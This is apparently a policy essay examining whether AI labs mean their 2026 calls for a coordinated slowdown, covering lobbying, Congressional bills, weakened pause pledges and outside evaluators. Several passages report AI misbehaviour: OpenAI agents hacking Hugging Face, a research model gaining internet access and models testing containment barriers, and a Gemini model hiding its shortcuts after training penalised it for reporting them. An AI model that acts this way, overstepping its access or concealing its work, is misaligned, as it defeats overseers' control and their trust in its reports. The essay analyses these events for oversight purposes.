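The election, which fell between the leak and the essay, may explain part of the change. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the Democrats to be much more willing to regulate AI when they take over Congress in January. Amodei may have dropped a demand he could no longer win. He had also opposed overriding state laws in 2025, when Congress considered doing so without putting any federal rules in their place. Given that history, the October draft is more surprising than the November position.

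Anthropic's proposals can also be compared with the safety groups' own requests. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and that states stay free to add to them. Anthropic's October draft met neither request. Amodei's November principles meet most of both, so by then the safety groups, Yandle's Baptists, and the company that critics call a bootlegger were asking for similar things.

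### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

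| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Main power over labs | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Binding standards, and blocking models that look too dangerous |
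| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
| Nearest request from a lab | OpenAI's call in September for common testing and independent assessment | Altman's licensing agency of 2023 | Amodei's five principles |

Two of the three bills appeared only that week, and Hashim and colleagues record no company's position on any of them. The last row of the table therefore compares the bills with what the labs have said they want, and a match does not mean that a lab endorses the bill. Zuckerberg and Huang have not asked for anything like the three bills. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that OpenAI was the most supportive of the separate bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. But Parekh points out that OpenAI's 30 November proposal gives the government no role.

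The SAFE AI Act would be the hardest test for Anthropic because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, so a careful company would not have to pay for an accident. If he backs the rest of the act while his lobbyists work to remove the liability rule, Karpf's remark about penalties will look prescient.

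### Lobbying and campaign money

The labs' lobbying spending has grown quickly from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to a record $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times). Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter.

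Meta still spends far more on lobbying than either OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Transformer, it spent $26.29 million in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $3 million. It spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had spent in six months. So Meta, which rejected a coordinated slowdown, has the largest lobbying budget of the three, although it also lobbies on many issues besides AI.

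Campaign money far exceeds all of this. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterm elections. Much of it went to two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
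|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Anthropic, $40 million; Amodei, $1 million |
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Most of these figures come from Stan, while Earle reported Anthropic's $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's own gift and adds that Anthropic's money went to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on election campaigns. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a network that gets money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections.

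Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In June he lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on that contest, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

Companies that wanted the same moat would be unlikely to spend this much fighting each other. The spending suggests that Leading the Future's donors want fewer rules and Anthropic wants more. The donations can't show whether Anthropic wants more rules because it thinks they are necessary or because they would burden it less than its rivals.

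They do raise a question about Brockman, who had become one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a network that campaigns for light regulation, before he and Altman proposed in November that all labs accept limits on superintelligence. He could reply that he wants a single national limit and objects only to differing state ones. If so, he could ask Leading the Future to campaign for the national limit. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

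### Self-interest and good rules

A rule can be good even if a company that supports it would profit from it. In 1986 DuPont, then the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It probably expected to profit from selling substitutes. The limits still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

Defenders of the labs also argue that a company seeking a moat would not ask for limits that slow the leader most, and their best example is the waiting period. Suppose a leading lab produces a new generation of models every four months and a slower rival every six, and a 60-day rule adds two months to each cycle. The leader would fall from three generations a year to two, a loss of a third, while the rival would fall from two to one and a half, a loss of a quarter. Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest,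 would be asking for a law that helps slower labs keep up.

The argument has a gap, because the same essay asks for measures that would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mowshowitz lists three chip-export bills that Amodei supports, all meant to keep advanced chips from China, where companies make the best open-weight models. Amodei supports the bills on security grounds, an argument he made long before those models threatened his revenue. But the bills would also spare Anthropic some competition, whatever he intends.

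His record is better evidence against the moat reading. In 2023 and 2024, when politicians were unusually willing to listen to lab leaders, Anthropic did not ask for burdensome rules. According to his June essay, the company concluded that early laws might create pointless compliance work while missing the real risks, so it settled for supporting transparency. He was still arguing for limited rules this January.

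### What a moat-builder would ask Congress for

A company that wants a moat will care most about details that few voters read. It will prefer costs that are the same for every developer to fees that rise with revenue, and it will resist exemptions for small firms. It will try to restore the override of state laws late in the negotiations, and to make compliance a defence in court. If legislators offer to limit either how fast AI advances or how far, a company in the lead will choose the limit on speed.

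The labs have a chance to prove their critics wrong by supporting an exemption from the slowdown for open-weight models that independent tests find harmless. A lab worried only about catastrophe should be happy to do this, however many customers those models take from it.

The timetable of the SAFE AI Act may be the most useful test of this reading. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which means mid-2028 at the earliest. Hashim reports that Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. A company that shared Clark's view would be pressing Congress to shorten the delay, while one that wanted protection from future competitors could accept it.

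## How earlier promises fared

The labs have been making promises about their own conduct since 2018, and competition had tested several of those promises before the September 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown. Nobody can yet check how the labs will lobby when a bill to limit the pace of AI development comes to a vote.

### Musk and the pause letter

Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 while setting up a competitor, X.AI, which he had registered in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out. He announced the company in July, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause didn't seem realistic. It released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

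Musk did not strictly break a promise, because the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and the first Grok was weaker. But that limit also made his signature weak evidence of sincerity. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would not have held back a company that had no model yet, and it would have given him time to catch up with the leaders, so a sincere founder and a cynical one would both have signed.

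Musk explained in July that others would build the technology anyway, so he should build it well. It is fair to judge that explanation by how careful his lab then was. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the lab, then called xAI. They gave it a failing grade, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

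In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

At the time, OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to sell. A year later it set up a profit-making arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest in November 2023, when, according to press reports, the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger that never happened.

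By early 2026 an outsider could have argued that the trigger had been met. Amodei was saying that AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, and the index's reviewers scored his company's safety practices above OpenAI's. OpenAI could have answered that it was just as close to AGI itself, or that a rival with a C+ for safety was not the kind of project it had meant. Unlike most of the 2026 statements, the clause specifies both an action and a numerical trigger. But OpenAI alone decides whether anyone has met the trigger, so the clause has never constrained it.

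### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic's first costly act was to delay releasing Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had mostly caught up with it. CSET's researchers were impressed that Anthropic gave up a few months' revenue, but it may have given up much more, since OpenAI used those months to make ChatGPT the best-known product in the industry.

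The restraint did not last. In March 2024 Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as better than GPT-4, and by 2026 the company was at the front of the race. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, with some runs costing under $50.

People dispute whether this broke a promise. Some who had spoken to Anthropic's leaders said they had understood that the company would not push the frontier, but it never published such a commitment. Amodei now defends being in front. He argues that a leading company can do more to move its rivals towards good practices, though he concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can also do this to some extent. He also wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz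 thinks this is true of only some decisions, and that events sometimes left the company no choice.

Anthropic held back again in 2026, when it kept Mythos from the general public and released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June. Self-interest explains part of that, because selling a tool that can break into every operating system would invite lawsuits. It is a weaker explanation for the 2022 delay, which looks like the conduct of a player in an assurance game, who holds back only until another player moves. The delay also shows how little such a player can achieve alone, since it did not stop OpenAI from starting the chatbot race.

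### The safety frameworks

The most detailed promises are in the labs' safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities each company will test for and the safeguards it will have in place before it goes further. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI.

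In that first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements for security and testing. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models reached a level before the required safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would consult governments first.

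Thirteen months later, the second version had a much wider exception. In a footnote to the May 2025 text, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. A footnote in 2023 had ruled out this excuse. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

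The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) went further and split the company's old commitments in two. Anthropic would maintain a set of fairly modest safeguards whatever anyone else did. The more demanding commitments, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said "we cannot commit to following" alone. It still promised to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will delay, but only while it keeps that lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

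According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it is well ahead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In a later revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but neither statement obliges it to do anything.

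OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called "a living document", allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the release of a model with highly dangerous capabilities if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also added a clause that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). Under the clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

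Google DeepMind was the quickest to weaken its promise. It said in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, that if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or add further protocols. Nine months later it wrote that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar. The index's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

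| | Original promise | How long before rivals' conduct could loosen it | What a lax rival can now excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | 13 months, apart from extreme emergencies | Going ahead without the stronger safeguards, unless Anthropic clearly leads |
| OpenAI | Release nothing above "medium" risk | 16 months | Weaker requirements, under four conditions |
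| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or add protocols, if safeguards aren't ready | 9 months | Not adopting the protocols |

OpenAI's version is the strictest of the three, but all of them rest on reasoning that fails when every lab uses it. Suppose that each of five labs would add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe by going ahead without safeguards. Each decides that its own 2 points hardly matter next to its rivals' 8. Together they produce a 10 per cent risk that none of them would have accepted alone. A promise not to raise the overall risk "meaningfully" doesn't prevent this, because each lab can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others.

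### Two attempts to keep score

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores how well the companies kept them, using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with the whole team.

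The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The leading AI labs did much better, as the table below shows. For a slowdown, the differences between promises matter more than the average. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. But 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, which is expensive and brings in no customers. The average score for that was about 17 per cent.

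A low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some high scores are equally uninformative, since companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them. None of the 30 indicators required a company to delay a model or give up a sale, so a score of 80 per cent is a poor guide to whether a company would slow down.

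The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| | White House indicators met, according to Wang and colleagues | Overall grade from the Future of Life Institute | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety |
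|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| xAI | Never signed | F (0.65) | D | F |

The institute campaigns for a halt to the race and wrote the 2023 pause letter, and some of its reviewers have publicly argued for similar measures, so readers may want to discount the harshness of the grades. The ranking is harder to dismiss because it roughly matches the one from the White House study, which used a different method. The index's most relevant finding, which anyone can check against the companies' frameworks, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities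 grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

### Never meant, or too expensive to keep?

A cynic will conclude that the labs never meant their first promises. The companies say they have learned that a lab cannot keep a promise to stop alone while its competitors continue. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful research. Either explanation could account for a loosened promise, so telling them apart requires looking at the details.

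Competition can't have been new to Anthropic in 2026, because the company had discussed competitors in 2023 and decided that they were no excuse. This counts against its account. It could, however, have learned since then that governments would not make its rivals follow. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, as saying that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". They also point out that a company with that view should have been pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

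Anthropic dropped the promise because of a forecast, not because it had tried to keep it and failed. It conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals took over, "has not yet arisen". The timing is also awkward. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. An insincere company would abandon a promise just before it became hard to keep, but an honest one might also realise how hard it was only at that point.

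Anthropic's conduct under the old policy is better evidence that it meant what it said. In May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make biological weapons, it switched on the third level of safeguards as promised, which Karnofsky says took enormous effort. Eight days earlier, it had made the standard somewhat easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to guard against. That March, it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Still, it kept most of its promises. In 2024 it also published a list of its own lapses, the most trivial of which was a set of tests that finished three days late.

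How a company loosens a promise also matters. Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had: keep the pledge and pause, keep the pledge and quietly use the exception in the footnote, or drop the pledge and explain why. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer the third option, because the second would have rewarded the company for pretending that it contributed little to the risk. They also value what Anthropic offered in exchange, such as a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant new dangers. But the company still largely assesses its own work, and for more than two years it had let people believe that the pause commitment was binding, which can only have helped it recruit.

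On balance, the record suggests that Anthropic meant its promise in 2023 and badly underestimated what it would have to give up to keep it. There is too little evidence to judge Google DeepMind, because it seems never to have had to give up anything noticeable under its framework. OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. In May 2026 it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework as its models approached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That resembles Anthropic's timing in February. But OpenAI also disclosed that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it added monitoring. A company that only wanted to escape its own rules would have kept quiet about the threshold.

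Under both explanations, competition will probably defeat a lab's promise to pause alone, so a rival deciding whether to trust that promise should expect the same outcome. The explanations differ about a joint slowdown. If the labs never meant their promises, they would cheat on a joint agreement too, but if competition defeated those promises, the labs would keep their word under an agreement that removed it. No lab has yet had the chance to keep or break a conditional promise of that kind, so the record is much weaker evidence about the offers of 2026 than critics assume. It does show that the labs arrived at their offers to slow down if others do by adding exceptions to earlier promises to pause if necessary.

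### What to expect from each company

Four leading labs pledged to pause on their own if their safeguards fell behind, and none of the pledges survived intact. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next such pledge survives intact. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that four failures don't imply that success is impossible. The result is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. But the labs copied one another's frameworks, so the four failures are not independent. If they count as a single observation, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or about 33 per cent. The three pledges in the table of frameworks lasted between 9 and 16 months before rivals' conduct became a general excuse not to pause, so a similar pledge might not last through the year or two that Amodei hopes a slowdown would gain.

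Readers can reasonably expect Anthropic to keep a promise that would set it back by weeks or months. It delayed Claude in 2022, introduced promised safeguards in 2025, and held back Mythos in 2026. Anthropic itself has said that a promise that could make it lose the lead is different.

OpenAI has the best score for the White House commitments, and it will probably publish tests and admit outsiders when it says it will. Its record is worse on promises that require scarce resources. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. Former staff told reporters the next year that the team never got it, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI has not had to give up anything under the charter clause in eight years. The main evidence that it will make such sacrifices is the training run it put on hold in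 August 2026.

Google DeepMind has made weaker promises than either and qualified them sooner. It keeps procedural commitments about as well as they do, but nobody has yet seen it give up anything substantial to keep a pledge about pace, so the general rate of 17 to 33 per cent is the fairest guide. Meta did worse on both scorecards and has also weakened its pause pledge, so it belongs at the lower end of that range.

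Musk's company has almost no record of promises to judge. It never signed the White House commitments, and 2026 was the first year it did not answer the index's survey. The one relevant precedent is that Musk endorsed a pause while building a lab, and a reader could fairly give no weight to his three words of agreement in September.

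## What the labs have done since September 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each given up some time in the race and let outside assessors in. Google and SpaceXAI are harder to judge, because neither Hassabis nor Musk promised anything in September that anyone could check.

Some of the steps the labs describe are only plans, such as rules for models they haven't built yet. A lab that started a training run late has taken a real step, because it can't get the time back. No law required any of the steps below, but a company may have little choice about stopping after a serious accident, so stopping then is weaker evidence that it wants the whole field to slow down.

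### Anthropic

Within five weeks, Anthropic kept the one unconditional promise in Amodei's September essay. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes a METR team that had begun receiving access much like an employee's. Six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can make them remove some sensitive details. Anthropic has also hired SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

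This was a real and voluntary act, but a smaller change than the September essay implied, because METR was already working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff began an assessment there on 12 August, a month before the essay. By 29 October they had held about 15 interviews and gone through internal data on training, staffing and the company's use of AI.

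The terms on which METR evaluated Anthropic's models improved during the autumn. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of access through the interface that outside developers use, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. By November, METR was publishing its own reports and could tell readers whether Anthropic had cut anything important.

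Anthropic kept releasing models. It released Opus 5.5 in September and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. It includes a list of voluntary steps, which Parekh sets out in full.

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work can still use it.
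- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to safety work. More than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior.
- It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, get better.

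By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic had made the security repairs and the first staff transfers, and part of the pretraining delay had passed, since November was over. The 14-day wait had only been announced, because it applies only once Anthropic has trained another model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the wait after one model without breaking its word.

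Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the pause in releases as a way to let safety measures keep up. The pause came at a convenient moment, because a lab loses least by holding back its next model when it has just released a strong one. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that customers could still buy everything Anthropic already sold. The pause will hurt Anthropic's business in 2027 if rivals have newer models by then and Anthropic doesn't.

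The pretraining delay seems to have been voluntary. Amodei says that no incident prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the delay in the context of mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally, so the company had a reputation to repair. But its critics could hardly have demanded the delay of a training run whose starting date they didn't know, and Anthropic could have begun in November without telling anyone. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei also said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, but he didn't say how much progress would be enough.

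### OpenAI

OpenAI stopped work more abruptly than Anthropic did, and twice, but each time something had gone wrong first.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August, for two weeks according to Axios. The pause looks more like damage control than restraint. *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and noticed only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A lab would stop training to fix a problem like that whether or not it thought the industry was moving too fast.

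The second pause began on 20 September, eight days after Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development. A research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

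A lab that cared only about money might well have paused too, since a second Hugging Face incident could have set it back far more than 11 days. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wants the whole field to slow down. It is better evidence that the company will stop when it thinks it has lost control of a model, which an outsider could not have assumed in July.

The changes that outlasted the pause are more informative than the pause itself. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The reviews will slow every future model a little if reviewers sometimes refuse approval, but are only a formality if they never do.

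OpenAI did less well on Altman's other September pledge. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the terms of those agreements in detail.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined job. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could spot the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. The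 fourth assessor is Transluce.

The terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which lets readers draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

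Mowshowitz is glad that the work is happening and thinks the four are credible choices, but he says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Altman had promised to match Anthropic, which was giving evaluators access much like an employee's. OpenAI instead gives each assessor what it considers necessary for an agreed task, so it has kept about half of the pledge so far. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it presented them as fulfilling its promises to the White House and didn't mention Altman's. Mowshowitz hopes this pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

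OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month, so neither pause had taken it out of the race.

### Google and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks up to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Hassabis had said on 12 September that pacing was the right direction.

The contrast is embarrassing but proves less than it seems to. A company can release several versions of one generation of models without speeding up its research, and Google must have done much of the work on these versions before September. The same is true of the models Anthropic and OpenAI released in the autumn. If a lab had decided on 12 September to slow down, the effect would appear mainly in its 2027 models.

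In an October report on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a frank account of one of its own mistakes. A training run had accidentally penalised a model for writing about the shortcuts it took, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention then more than tripled. Other labs can learn from this, and Google had no obvious need to publish it. But publishing it does nothing to slow Google down, and Hassabis had not said that Google would slow down.

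Musk's statement that "Dario is right" gave outsiders even less to check. He had earlier proposed that labs test one another's models. That would be easy to try, since he could give a rival an unreleased model without anyone's permission. His company's clearest obligation comes instead from an agreement with the government.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Anthropic says one of the commitments is to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

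Deadlines were added to the Accord on 3 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Meta and Nvidia are on that list even though Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. Since companies accepted the same duties whether or not they want to slow down, no one will be able to tell which ones do by seeing who meets the December deadline. The six also have very different amounts of work to do to fulfill the duties. Anthropic already has outside evaluators and a large safety staff, while SpaceX has more to build, judging by its lab's failing grade for safety in July.

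The Accord also makes the labs' motives harder to judge. Their government hadn't asked them to invite evaluators in before 29 September, but since then doing so has also helped them stay on good terms with the White House. Amodei and Altman both made their pledges before the Accord, which counts in their favour, but Altman's company carried out a weaker version of his afterwards.

### Computing

The labs had arranged to buy enormous amounts of computing before their leaders called for a slowdown, and the industry's purchases kept growing afterwards.

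Anthropic's commitments total $750 billion, and Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. Musk's lab had raised $20 billion that January, partly to spend on data centres and equipment too. These figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Nvidia reported in November that its quarterly revenue, almost all from data centres, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

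A lab that sincerely wants a slowdown might still buy all those chips, because it needs them to serve customers and do safety research, and it may have signed the contracts years ago. But it would have to keep paying during a slowdown, which would make a long one more painful and gives us a reason to doubt that the lab would accept it.

How a lab uses its chips would be better evidence of sincerity than how many it buys. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power labs may use for AI research to Amodei's approach of blocking models that pass certain thresholds. An embedded evaluator could check that a lab was complying with such a cap even while the lab's data centres grew.

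### How much time the delays buy

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. The model tracks two milestones: an AI system that matches the best humans at AI research and can fully automate that research, and a system that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
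|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Under the same model, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

These figures are all medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. He rightly calls that generous, since Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could make many small improvements without waiting. The figures for the 14-day wait also depend on Anthropic keeping it up for the whole period in which AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, but Amodei has promised only an experiment.

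A simpler calculation than the group's own shows why a 14-day wait doesn't cost 14 days. Researchers keep working while they wait, but with the previous model. Suppose they work at speed *o* with the old model and *n* with the new one. During a wait of *W* days they fall behind by *W*(*n* − *o*), and once they have the new model they need *W*(*n* − *o*)/*n* days to catch up. The delay is therefore

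*W* × (1 − *o*/*n*).

If research goes 1.5 times as fast with each new model as with its predecessor, *o*/*n* is 2/3 and a 14-day wait sets research back by a little under five days. When AI does so much of the work that the old model is nearly useless by comparison, the loss approaches the full 14 days. A wait therefore slows research only a little today, but it would slow research more as self-improvement accelerated, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown.

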